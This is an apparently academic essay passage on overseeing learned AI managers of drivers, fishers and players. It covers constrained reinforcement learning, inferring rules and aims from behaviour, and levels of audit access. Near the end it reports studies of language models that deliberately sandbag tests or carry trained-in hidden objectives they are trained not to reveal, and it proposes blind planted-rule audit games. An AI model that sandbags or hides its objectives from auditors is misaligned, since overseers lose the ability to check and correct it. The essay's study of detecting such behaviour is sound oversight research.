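maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

A common method is to train the manager to maximize E[Σ rₜ] − λ(E[Σ cₜ] − d) instead, where λ sets how much weight the cost gets relative to the reward. The training program raises λ while the expected cost is above the cap d and lowers it, though never below zero, while the expected cost is below the cap.

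On the ride-hailing platform with ten drivers and enough work for eight, let cₜ be the number of drivers without work on day t, and let the cap on the expected total be 60 over 30 days. The rotating manager and the excluding manager both leave two drivers idle each day, so both cost exactly 60 and meet the cap. Training under this cap could therefore still produce the manager that permanently shuts out two drivers. Because the cap applies to an expected value, it also permits rare disasters. In a city with enough work for everyone, a manager could meet it by leaving nobody idle in four months out of five and all ten drivers idle throughout the fifth.

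A limit on each decision rules this out. Suppose the platform is not allowed to leave any driver without offers for more than four days in a row. A small program counts the days, and on the fifth it overrides the manager and sends the driver some trips. The rotating manager never triggers this program, since each driver has one day off in five. The excluding manager triggers it repeatedly. The two drivers can use those trips to raise their acceptance rates, which may eventually end their exclusion, even if the regulator who set the limit doesn't know about the 80-offer rule.

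A limit on each decision applies only to what the manager does, but the harm may depend on how the agents respond. The platform could comply by offering the driver one badly paid trip at the far edge of the city. A cap on expected cost can cover the harm itself, such as lost earnings, but then someone has to predict how the agents will behave. If the drivers in the city behave differently from those in training, the real cost may exceed the cap.

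Pernpeintner (2021), from the same research group as Oesterle, combined the two ideas by limiting the expected cost of every step. The algorithm estimates what each agent will do next from counts of its past actions in each state. It then forbids likely and costly actions one at a time until the expected cost of the next step falls below a preset value. Pernpeintner proved that this keeps the expected cost below that value without restricting the agents unnecessarily. However, the proof concerns the cost estimated from past behaviour, and Oesterle acknowledges that the predictions can fail when behaviour shifts.

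Limits don't always reduce performance. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tested three ways of keeping a single learner away from irrelevant actions, such as driving a car into a wall. These led to higher final rewards and faster learning than having no limits. But those actions were useless to the learner anyway, whereas a limit that protects people will sometimes forbid an action that would increase the reward.

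### How much a test can show

To test a manager by its results, we choose a measure and an acceptable value, run the manager and check whether it meets that value. If a manager causes a serious failure on a fraction p of days, the chance of n independent days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 simulated days without a failure, we can be fairly confident that failures happen on fewer than 0.3 per cent of days, which could still mean about one failure a year.

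This calculation assumes that the test days resemble the real ones, which is doubtful when agents adapt. In the shared-pool game, for instance, the gain under one version of the manager grew from the first game to the third. A test on real people also needs a comparison group. Drivers in one city compete for the same trips, so an operator who gave the new manager to half of them would also affect the other half. Assigning whole cities at random would be better.

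### The coordination game on a circle

In 2022, Oesterle and colleagues judged a learned manager only by its results. Their agents sat in a circle, and each played one of several cards at every step. An agent saw only its own card and those of its two neighbours. The manager saw all the cards and received a reward of 1 if everyone had played the same card and 0 otherwise.

The researchers compared three systems. The ungoverned system had no manager, and each agent earned 1 whenever its card matched both neighbours' cards. The governed system added the manager and kept the same rewards for the agents. In the fully controlled system, the agents received the manager's all-or-nothing reward instead, which gave them no information about local success. The researchers trained each system ten times at each of four sizes, with five million steps per run.

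| Agents | Cards | Ungoverned | Fully controlled | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Fairly good | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 | 5 | Struggled | Good | Good |
| 15 | 7 | No success | About half as good as the governed system | Best of the three |
| 20 | 10 | No success | No success | Success in more than 15–20% of steps in four of ten runs |

At the largest size, only the governed system ever got all the agents to play the same card. This supports the idea that a manager can steer agents it doesn't understand. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could steer a manager, because the agents and the manager in this game had nearly the same goal. Oesterle and colleagues leave conflicting goals to future work. Ten managers with the same design and training also performed very differently, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others, and each trained manager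 needs its own test.

### What the degree of restriction hides

A regulator who wants to know how strictly a manager controls its agents might start with the degree of restriction, the share of actions that it forbids. For agent i it is

ρᵢ = 1 − (number of actions allowed to agent i) / (number of actions in total)

and the figure for the whole system is the average over all agents. With five agents and three cards, suppose the manager allows three agents one card each and the other two agents two cards each. The first three have a degree of 2/3 and the others 1/3, so the average is (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3)/5, or about 0.53. If every agent may play only one card, the degree is 2/3, the highest possible value here.

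Oesterle and colleagues found roughly equal degrees of restriction in the governed and the fully controlled systems, although the two systems' success differed greatly at the larger sizes. With 20 agents, the successful governed runs had a degree of about 0.5, which is about the same as that of an untrained manager, whose policy is random.

The degree can't distinguish these managers because it doesn't depend on which actions they forbid. If all 20 agents may play only cards 1 to 5, the degree is 0.5 and the agents have fewer cards to agree on. If each agent may play its own random five of the ten cards, the degree is still 0.5, but the chance that a particular card is open to everyone is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so the agents almost certainly can't coordinate. The degree also rises when a manager forbids something an agent couldn't have done anyway, so the researchers recommend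 counting only feasible actions when these vary.

They credit the governed system's success to the freedom that the manager left its agents, but freedom alone can't explain it, because the fully controlled system left about as much freedom and failed. The only difference in the set-up was the agents' reward. Only agents that could tell when they matched their neighbours made good use of their freedom.

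The researchers also tried to make the manager less restrictive by training it on r − αρ, where α is a fixed weight. The reward fell sharply, even without counting the penalty. The manager dropped nearly all restrictions early in training and only later found more effective ones. In many runs it never received any reward, even at small sizes. This makes sense, since until all agents agree, the manager receives no reward and can improve its score only by forbidding less. A cap on the degree of restriction might have reduced the reward less, because λ can fall to zero while the manager stays under the cap, whereas α penalises every restriction from the first step.

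### Limits in later experiments

Oesterle later compared closing roads with charging tolls in simulated traffic. On a random network with 59 junctions, both reduced the average travel time by about 3 per cent, so a test of the average alone would not have distinguished them. But under the tolls, drivers who cared more about money had significantly longer journeys, while the closures affected everyone about equally. In a second set of networks, closures reduced travel times by a few percentage points more than tolls did. The comparison is somewhat biased towards closures, because Oesterle had picked the first network for having a road whose closure helps, and the best closures in the second set were already known. *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* (Oesterle, Grams and Bartelt, 2024) provides software for adding changing restrictions to other multi-agent simulations, which should make such comparisons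 easier.

These experiments limit the managed agents. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, limit the manager itself, a program that learns which of seven financial AI agents should do each task. Without limits, such a program can end up choosing the same agent every time. The researchers therefore correct the program after every learning step. If the step takes its settings outside a permitted region, they move the settings back to the nearest permitted point:

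θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ + α rₜ ∇log π(chosen agent))

The part in brackets is the ordinary learning step, which makes a choice more likely after a success (rₜ = 1) and less likely after a failure (rₜ = −1). If the result falls outside the permitted region, the function Π moves it back inside. The learning program can't change this region.

The table shows the results at the faster of two learning speeds. Concentration is the highest selection probability that any agent had at the end.

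| Task | Average reward, unlimited | Average reward, limited | Concentration, unlimited | Concentration, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 0.362 | 0.358 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Payments monitoring | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Financial reporting | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The limits barely reduced reward, but they also achieved little, since one agent still had about 95 per cent of the probability in two of the three tasks. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz correctly emphasise that concentration stayed below 100 per cent, but that would hardly reassure a regulator worried about dependence on a single agent. The experiments also took place in a simulation with artificial rewards and a perfect judge of success.

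A cap on concentration can fail to prevent one agent from dominating. In the same study, a fixed selection rule had a concentration below 0.3 in all three tasks, so it would have passed such a cap. Yet when the researchers counted the rule's actual choices, they found that one agent had received a large share of the work from the beginning.

The program also records how often it has to correct a learning step, which could help an overseer. It made corrections 19 per cent of the time in payments monitoring and almost never in fraud detection. A high rate is a warning that training keeps pushing against the limit, and the overseer can use it without understanding the network.

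### Harms that nobody thought to measure

Critics can object that people have to foresee a harm before they can set a limit or design a test for it. An example in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* (Oesterle and Sharon, 2023) shows how easily a harm can escape notice. Two firms choose how much to produce, each unit costs 12 to make, and the price is 120 minus their total output. Without a limit, each firm produces 36 units, the price is 48, and each earns a profit of 36 × (48 − 12) = 1,296. If neither may produce more than 27, each earns 27 × (66 − 12) = 1,458, but buyers pay 66 per unit instead of 48.

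Oesterle and Sharon present this as an improvement for all players, and it does increase their measure, the sum of the players' profits. But it also raises the price from 48 to 66. The customers aren't players in the game, so a restriction that works like a cartel would pass a test based on this measure.

Defenders of limits can reply that some limits protect against harms nobody has foreseen. An operator could introduce each new version of a manager to 1 per cent of drivers first, and switch back to the old one if complaints rise. A regulator could restrict how far a manager may depart from a version that has passed its tests. Oesterle and colleagues expect self-driving cars to need roughly this kind of limit, in the form of a certificate that lets them keep learning but only close to the approved policy. Defenders can add that explanations require foresight too. Zheng and colleagues found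 the side effects of their tax schedules by measuring incomes, not by reading the schedules.

The reply is convincing for harms that appear quickly and that the operator can undo, but less so for harms that are small for each person and build up slowly. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz concede that even with limited concentration, some agents may systematically get too little work. Similarly, if a platform offered women 3 per cent fewer trips than men, no driver would notice it from her own app, and complaints might never rise. A statistician could find the gap in the platform's records, but only if she thought of comparing women with men. Someone who could read the rule might notice that it penalises drivers who avoid nights, which would give her a reason to make that comparison.

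Limits and tests also don't give the managed agents reasons for the manager's rules. Oesterle concedes that the policies this kind of manager learns are hard to interpret and can change unpredictably. He also argues that people governed by a manager will accept its rules only if someone can explain them.

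## Whether observation can identify the manager's rule and aim

Suppose a harbour office has recorded every landing in a bay for ten years, and neither of the two crews has ever landed 3 tonnes in a day. A manager may forbid it, or the crews may not want to because they would have to haul in the third tonne after dark. People who hope to infer a manager's rule and aim from outside need to tell these explanations apart. Those who demand readable rules or access to the network doubt that this is possible.

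Suppose each crew chooses a daily catch of 1, 2 or 3 tonnes with probability proportional to exp(u), where u is the payoff of that catch, and catches of 1 and 2 tonnes both have a payoff of 0. If the manager forbids 3 tonnes, each crew lands 1 tonne on half of all days and 2 tonnes on the other half. If there is no ban but a catch of 3 tonnes has a payoff of −10, a crew lands 3 tonnes about once in 120 years and otherwise behaves the same. Ten years of records will probably contain no such catch in either case. The difference would matter if, for example, the price of fish doubled, because crews deterred only by the low payoff might start to land 3 tonnes, whereas a ban would still hold.

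Methods for inferring constraints from behaviour rely on information that isn't in the record. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from a description of the task without constraints and looks for the constraints that make the observed behaviour most likely. Suppose the office knows that crews with no manager land 1, 2 and 3 tonnes equally often. The chance that such a crew avoids 3 tonnes for 30 days in a row is (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000, so a ban is by far the better explanation. The office can draw this conclusion only because it already knew what the crews wanted.

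*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Most algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that the observer knows the rewards and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This method will miss any ban on something the agents wouldn't have done anyway. Such a ban has no effect until the agents or their circumstances change.

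Even an observer who knows about a limit may be unable to work out what the agents want. Imagine a crew whose catch may average at most 2 tonnes a day, and which lands 1, 2 and 3 tonnes equally often. If bigger catches earn the crew nothing extra, it has no reason to prefer any of the three. If each extra tonne earns it k more, it would land more without the cap. In the standard model of noisy choice, the cap works like a penalty per tonne just high enough to bring the average down to 2. This penalty cancels k, so the crew again lands all three catches equally often. The observer can therefore conclude only that k isn't negative.

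*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this. Without constraints, the behaviour of such an agent determines its rewards up to changes of the form η(s) − γE[η(s′)], where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. These changes only move reward between earlier and later steps, so they don't affect which policy is best. When a constraint restricts what the agent does, its behaviour no longer determines its rewards even to that extent.

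### One behaviour, many games

Observers face more uncertainty when agents respond to one another. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with two hunters who each choose to hunt either a stag or a hare. Each cell in the table gives the first hunter's payoff, then the second's.

| Choices | Stag hunt | Stag always pays | One stag hunter is enough |
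|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First stag, second hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| First hare, second stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hares | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An observer who has only ever seen both hunters go for the stag can't rule out any of these games. If she assumes the hunters are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own choice, she learns that a hunter whose partner goes for the stag earns at least as much from the stag as from a hare, but the other payoffs could be anything.

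If a manager pays the hunters, these numbers include its payments, and a regulator may need to know them to predict what happens when the population changes. Suppose a newcomer who always hunts hares replaces one of the hunters. In the stag hunt, the remaining hunter does better by switching to hares, so cooperation ends. If the stag always pays, the remaining hunter keeps hunting it, and the newcomer would gain by joining in. If one stag hunter is enough, the remaining hunter also continues, but at a loss, while the newcomer earns 2 and has no reason to change.

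It helps if the hunters make mistakes, because the observer then sees what they do when their partner deviates. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which the first hunter chooses more randomly than the second. In the notation of DIML, the method that infers hidden payoffs from how agents learn, the first has β = 0.5 and the second has β = 1. They hunt the stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing the stag over a hare when the partner hunts the stag, and let y be what a hunter gains by choosing a hare over the stag when the partner hunts a hare. Then

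0.5 · (0.89x − 0.11y) = ln(0.78/0.22)

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11)

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which fits the stag hunt and neither of the other games. But the observer has to know both values of β and that the game is the same for both hunters. If the hunters had the same β and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical and wouldn't determine x and y.

In larger games, the observer has far too few equations. If two crews each choose among three catches, there are nine joint outcomes and 18 payoffs, but the crews' equilibrium behaviour provides only four independent numbers, two probabilities per crew. From these she can work out what an action earns on average over the other crew's choices, but not what it earns against each of them. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the payoffs can be determined up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each payoff is the sum of two parts,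 one depending on each player's action. The shared-pool game of Koster and colleagues isn't zero-sum, since everyone can gain at once.

An and Du, who developed DIML, can infer more about the manager because their agents are still learning and respond to what the other agents have just done. These responses provide data on many joint actions if the agents try enough of them and the observer assumes the right learning rule.

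### An aim or an error

The manager's own aim is at least as hard to identify. In the fishing example, a conservation manager and a cartel manager imposed the same ban when the price, in thousands per tonne, was 8 minus the total catch. An observer could tell the two apart by waiting until demand rises and the price becomes 12 minus the total catch. Four tonnes then sell for 32 thousand and six tonnes for 36 thousand, so the cartel manager would lift the ban and the conservation manager would keep it.

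If the manager lifts the ban, that is good evidence of a cartel. But if the ban stays, the manager may aim to protect the stock, or it may be a cartel manager that never encountered such prices in training and hasn't learned to respond to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone can't settle questions of this kind. They wrote about inferring what people want, but their argument applies to any decision-maker. They describe a policy π as the product of a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies, well or badly:

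p(R) = π

Any reward is compatible with any policy, because for every policy there is a planner that outputs it whatever the reward. The fishing manager might have no aim and a planner that always bans 3 tonnes, or it might aim to empty the bay and have a planner that always picks the worst action for that aim.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such far-fetched ones, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much shorter than a program for π itself. A program for a planner that ignores its reward and outputs π is hardly longer than that. The manager that tries to empty the bay and fails is about as simple as the competent conservationist, since we get one from the other by negating both p and R. They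 also argue, without a full proof, that explanations people would find reasonable are more complicated than the absurd ones.

More data can't reveal the manager's aim, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. That assumption also limits the result's implications for governance. A driver who wants to know how to get more trips needs the rule, and the proof doesn't rule out her learning it. The aim matters more to a regulator who has to decide whether the manager is legitimate or wants to predict what it will do after retraining.

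To infer an aim, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what the decision-maker is likely to want or how well it plans. Such assumptions are hard to state precisely for people, but a learned manager is an easier case because engineers know how they trained it. Standard training increases the reward, so a manager that consistently does the opposite of what its reward favours would be very surprising. Engineers can also use a simulator to measure how close the manager comes to the best possible score for each candidate aim. This evidence comes from the manager's training history and from experiments, so someone who only watches the manager at work doesn't have it.

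### Whether a correct inference lasts

Suppose an investigator has correctly worked out how a manager and its drivers behave in one city. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained in 1976 why such findings may not hold under a different policy. Economists used to estimate the workings of an economy from past data and then simulate new policies with the same estimates. In his notation,

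yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains policy and other outside influences, e is random, and θ stands for the numbers that economists estimate. The simulations make sense only if θ stays the same when the policy changes. But θ reflects people's decisions, and those depend on what people expect, which usually changes with the policy.

One of Lucas's examples is consumption. People spend a fraction k of what they regard as their permanent income, while their actual income also has temporary ups and downs. If V_P is the variance of permanent income and V_T that of the temporary part, a regression of spending on income gives the slope

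k · V_P / (V_P + V_T)

Suppose drivers spend 90 per cent of their permanent income, and permanent differences make up three quarters of the variance in their pay. The slope of spending on pay is then 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If a new manager pays more irregular bonuses and permanent differences fall to half of the variance, the slope falls to 0.45. The drivers still spend 90 per cent of their permanent income, but a forecast based on the old slope now overstates by 50 per cent how much more they spend when they earn more.

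Lucas adds that good forecasts don't prove that a model will hold under a new policy. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted for their latest errors. This is a sensible way to predict the near future, but a model that needs such adjustments may be useless for judging a policy nobody has tried. Similarly, an auditor who refits a surrogate rule every month may match the manager closely each time and still not know how well the rule would match in another city.

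For example, suppose a manager pays a bonus whenever fewer than ten drivers are waiting. In one city, drivers stop for dinner from six to eight, and an auditor finds that the surrogate "bonus from six to eight" matches the manager every day. Drivers in a second city have heard about the evening bonus, so they work from six to eight and have dinner afterwards. The shortage and the bonus now start at eight, so the surrogate is wrong all evening although the manager hasn't changed. The real rule holds in both cities, but an auditor who knew it would still need to know when drivers eat to predict when they receive bonuses.

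Lucas's argument shows that such relations can fail when policy changes, but some survive. Koster and colleagues used imitation players to predict how new groups of people would do under four different managers. The predictions closely matched the results for total gain, inequality, how many players stayed in the game and how long the pool lasted. This is probably because the recorded games came from many policies, with the weight on equal shares chosen at random, so the imitations could learn how people react to different rules. But the new players were also much like the recorded ones and were new to the game, whereas drivers who have worked under a manager for years have had more time to adapt to it.

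A manager's training can give it the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts planners trained alongside citizens who also learn with planners trained in an economy treated as fixed. The second kind never encounters people who adapt. The survey also describes MARL-BC, a simulated economy in which up to 529 households learn how much to work and spend. An auditor could use a simulation like this to create a second population, for example one with different skills, and test a surrogate there before anyone relies on it.

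### What more access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to an AI system. Black-box access lets auditors choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the system's internals, and white-box access includes all the weights and activations and the ability to retrain the system. "Outside-the-box" access is information about how developers built and use the system, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. An auditor who has only a log of the manager's decisions has less than black-box access, because she can't choose the inputs.

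For a learned manager, the main kinds of access compare as follows.

| Access | What investigators can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What the manager did in situations that came up | Which of several linked inputs it uses |
| Randomised probes | Which inputs change its interventions | How it reacts to rare combinations |
| Training objective and data | What engineers rewarded, and with which agents | Whether the finished policy serves that objective |
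| Weights | What the network would do in any situation they can specify | How agents will respond |

Random probes can easily miss behaviour that depends on a rare combination of inputs. Suppose a manager refuses to give a driver work only if six inputs each have one particular value out of ten. A random probe hits this combination one time in a million, so an auditor needs about three million probes for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If she has the network's weights, she can calculate which small changes to the inputs bring it closer to a refusal, and keep making those changes. This often takes far fewer attempts, but it fails if the output doesn't change until all six conditions are met.

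Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box tests depend too much on which inputs the auditors think of, and that developers who know the tests can fix those cases and leave the underlying flaw. They add that only internal access can provide good evidence that a system doesn't do something. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. If the model's activations don't reveal whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model can hardly be adapting its answers to that. Similarly, a manager can hardly be adapting its decisions to drivers' sex if its activations don't reveal it. However, a more complicated probe might detect this information even if a linear one doesn't.

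Operators object that auditors could leak their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. An operator could also give auditors a mock version of the system to develop their tests on, then run those tests on the real one.

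*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it works for every type of system, carries less risk than stronger forms of access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. For a manager, black-box access should often be enough to find the rule, since an auditor who can set the inputs can test her guesses directly. It is less useful for finding the aim, for which the training objective might help more than the weights. With a record of the objective, the auditor can see what training favoured. By Armstrong and Mindermann's result, she can't get that kind of information from behaviour.

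Experiments with language models give some evidence on both sides. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team examined ten models to find out which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. According to *AuditBench* (2026), black-box access was not enough to identify them. Several internal methods showed promise, but only after the team had learned which models were sandbagging, and the study warns that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked beforehand.

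*AuditBench* also reports an earlier game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. So investigators can find a model's aim, at least when they can assume that training gave it one.

### A test with planted rules

A similar game with learned managers could settle much of the dispute. Engineers would train, say, forty managers for a simulated platform and plant a rule or an aim in some of them, such as the 80-offer rule or a preference for high prices. Several teams would then investigate the managers without knowing what the engineers had planted. Some teams would get only logs, some could also choose inputs, and some would have the training objective or the weights.

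The teams should have to make predictions, because a description can sound right and still be useless. The engineers would test whether a team had found the rule by asking what the manager does in situations that no team has seen. They would test whether the team understood the rule's effects by asking what happens when the platform moves to drivers who behave differently. For the aim, they could ask what a manager trained in the same way would do in a changed world. In the fishing example, they could ask whether it would keep the ban if the price became 12 minus the catch. The engineers would first have to check that the planting had worked, since a manager trained to act as a cartel may not have become one.

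The questions must also be ones for which plausible explanations predict different answers. In the first city of the bonus example, a team that believes the rule is "bonus from six to eight" scores as well as a team that has found the real rule, and their scores differ only in the second city.

Such a test needs more cases than the sandbagging game had. Its designers say that ten models and one team were too few to estimate how often detection succeeds, and that they couldn't repeat the game with the same team because it was no longer blind. If teams identify 15 of 20 planted rules, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. Small simulated managers take little compute to train, so engineers could produce many more of them. If the managers are orchestrators that write down their reasons, engineers should also train them not to reveal the planted rule. *AuditBench*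 trains its language models this way because models that readily reveal what was planted in them are too easy to catch.

If teams with only logs and probes predict as well as teams with the weights, regulators can let operators keep their trade secrets. If the weights help predict behavior in new situations but not with new populations, regulators should put more effort into studying the managed agents. If every team fails on the managers with complicated rules, that would strongly support requiring readable ones.

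Researchers have run parts of the full test, but it is unclear whether anyone has run all of it. An and Du scored DIML against known mechanisms and, as a modest test on a new population, had it make predictions for agents with new learning settings. However, their test wasn't blind and involved no trained managers. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* tried its extracted rules on unfamiliar networks, but nobody had planted a rule for the researchers to find. The language-model games had planted behaviours and blind teams, but the models in them didn't manage anyone, so the teams never had to predict how a population would respond.

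## Whether readable rules cost performance or invite gaming

Operators could object to readable rules even if these were the only rules outsiders could reliably check. A simple rule may perform worse than a network, and people who know a rule may exploit it.

### The price of the shared-pool rule

In the traffic simulations, readable controllers beat neural ones at some junctions and lost to them at others. The best evidence with real people is Experiment 3 of Koster and colleagues. In Experiment 2, their neural manager had performed only as well as the simple rule they extracted from it, so they trained a better one. They first trained new imitation players on 990 recorded games instead of 537, now including games played under the rule and under the first neural manager. They then trained the new manager on these imitation players. Eighty groups of four people played under the new manager,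 and 80 groups played under the rule.

Players earned more in total under the network (z = 2.35), but their earnings were more equal under the rule (z = 5.64). These z-scores come from a rank test, which in effect compares every group under one manager with every group under the other. With n groups on each side, the share of these comparisons that a manager wins is about

1/2 + (z/n) · √((2n + 1)/12)

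For n = 80, this means a group under the network earned more than a group under the rule in about 61 per cent of comparisons, a real but modest advantage. The group under the rule had more equal earnings in about 76 per cent.

It isn't clear that the network earned more because it was a network. The rule contains one number that depends on how players behave, the exponent of 22, and the researchers chose it using older imitation players, while the network was trained with newer ones. Choosing the exponent again with the newer players might have closed some of the gap.

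The two managers also balanced total earnings and equality differently. In simulations, Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the network's training objective. Heavier penalties made earnings more equal but lowered the total. A network that made earnings as equal as the rule did would therefore probably have produced a lower total than the network in Experiment 3. Researchers would have to compare the rule with that more equal network to learn whether, and by how much, making the manager readable lowers total earnings.

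### Did players like the rule or the explanation?

After the game, players rated their agreement with eight statements about the manager they had just played with, on a five-point scale. The rule got better ratings than the network. Players found it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play with it again.

But, as in Experiment 2, the researchers had explained only the rule. Players under the network were told only its aim, and Koster and colleagues write that they made this message "intentionally less informative". Players could be expected to find an explained policy easier to understand than an unexplained one. The explanation may have influenced the other ratings too, because a player who gets nothing for two rounds will probably find that fairer if she knows why.

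Players under the rule may also have given better ratings because their earnings were more equal, and they could see on the screen what everyone had kept. Nobody played under both managers in Experiment 3 either, so the "preference" is a difference between separate groups' average ratings.

The researchers could easily have separated these influences by giving players under the rule the same message as players under the network. The message would have been true, because the researchers chose the rule's exponent to maximise total earnings. If ratings of the rule had then fallen to the network's level, the explanation would have been the cause of the higher ratings. If they had stayed high, players would have liked the rule itself or the equality that came with it.

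An operator can still use the ratings to judge whether people prefer a manager that comes with an explanation, but the ratings are weak evidence that people prefer simple policies.

### How to exploit a rule

The risk of gaming is a reason to keep a rule secret, not to make it unreadable. An operator can use a one-line rule without publishing it, as lenders do with some credit scores. But the managed agents need to know the rule to get most of the benefits of readability, such as being able to contest a decision.

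When the pool holds 200 units, the shared-pool rule gives each player 50, regardless of how much they returned before. A player who returns the sustainable 71 per cent keeps about 14 units. A player who knows the rule could instead keep all 50 while the others return their usual share.

1. The pool falls to 150. The rule now offers the cheater almost nothing and the other three about 50 each.
2. If those three return everything, the pool is full again. The next offers are equal, and the cheater can keep another 50.
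3. If they return only 71 per cent, the pool stays at 150 and the cheater stays out.

A player gains by cheating if the exclusion lasts at most two rounds, since the cheater has 50 units after three rounds and an honest player has 43. If the exclusion lasts three rounds, the honest player has 57 units by the end of it, more than the cheater's 50. How well the rule resists cheating therefore depends on how quickly the other players refill the pool.

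The instructions nearly revealed this weakness, since players read that a full field meant flowers for everyone. Yet the rule did nearly as well as the neural managers, so explaining it to players evidently didn't ruin it, at least over a single game of 40 rounds. We don't know whether the explanation lowered performance at all, because no group played under the rule without it.

Less encouragingly, total earnings declined when groups played three games in a row under proportional shares. Those players had read that the field would last if everyone kept 29 per cent, but that someone who took more might earn more than the others. We would expect this decline if people acted on the hint about taking more, but again there was no comparison group that had not read it.

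### Workers who found the loophole themselves

Keeping a rule secret prevents gaming only if people can't work the rule out. In Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy, workers learned to avoid the tax manager's taxes even though nobody had explained the manager to them.

The workers lowered their tax by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent on the first 160 coins of a year's income and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins each year, or 160 in total. A worker who earns 320 coins in one year and nothing in the next pays 80 + 16 = 96. If the two rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 32 coins in total and the alternating worker pays 96, so alternating saves tax only where the rate falls as income rises.

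In an earlier version of the study, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues found this kind of avoidance among simulated workers under both the learned schedule and Saez's tax formula, both of which charge lower rates on some high incomes than on lower ones. In the 2021 version, they did not observe it under the US federal schedule, whose rates only rise with income.

The workers received the current tax rates, the time left in the tax year, and an anonymous list of the previous year's incomes, but they didn't know how the manager's network would choose the next year's rates. They still found a strategy that worked across years, through trial and error over hundreds of millions of steps. Human workers can't practise that much, but they can tell each other what they find. A few drivers with acceptance rates between 75 and 85 per cent could discover the excluding manager's threshold of 80 per cent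 by comparing who still gets offers.

The learned schedule performed well even though workers avoided taxes. In the 2020 version, it scored 16 per cent higher than Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity. Workers avoided taxes under both, so this comparison alone might only mean that avoidance hurt Saez's formula more. But the learned schedule also did better than the federal schedule, which workers didn't game. These results already include any losses from avoidance, so they don't show how much better the learned schedule would have done without it.

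The result was good partly because the manager and the workers learned together. Training rewarded the manager for schedules that worked well after the workers had responded to them. If people invent a new trick later, the operator would have to retrain the manager to account for it, and someone would have to rewrite a fixed rule.

The 2020 version also tested a fixed learned schedule on people who played for real money and could see all the tax rates. The schedule achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's formula, and higher welfare when the welfare measure gave more weight to the poor. Some participants blocked other people's way or trapped them in corners, but this had nothing to do with taxes. The test is only weak evidence that people wouldn't game the schedule, since each tax year lasted 30 seconds.

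### When publishing a rule helps its owner

Researchers study this problem under the name of strategic classification. A classifier is a program that sorts people into groups, such as those who get a loan and those who don't. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and in the standard model chooses the x′ that maximises

benefit of the decision at x′ − c(x, x′)

Whether this harms the classifier's owner depends on what else changes along with x. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), paying off a debt to raise a credit score makes a person more creditworthy, while raising the score through a loophole doesn't. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) formally distinguishes improvement, which changes the outcome the owner cares about, from gaming, which changes only the features.

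*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) works out when a firm gains from publishing its hiring rule. In the model, the firm wants to hire talented people and looks at two features of each applicant. One makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other is merely more common among talented people, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort. If the rule is secret, applicants don't know what the second feature is.

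Suppose a platform has 50 skilled and 50 unskilled drivers, and offers some of them premium trips worth 300 euros a month to each driver. The platform makes 100 euros a month from each skilled driver it admits to these trips and loses 100 on each unskilled one because of complaints. Only the skilled drivers happen to fill in their whole profile, so the platform secretly admits everyone with a full profile and makes 5,000 euros a month.

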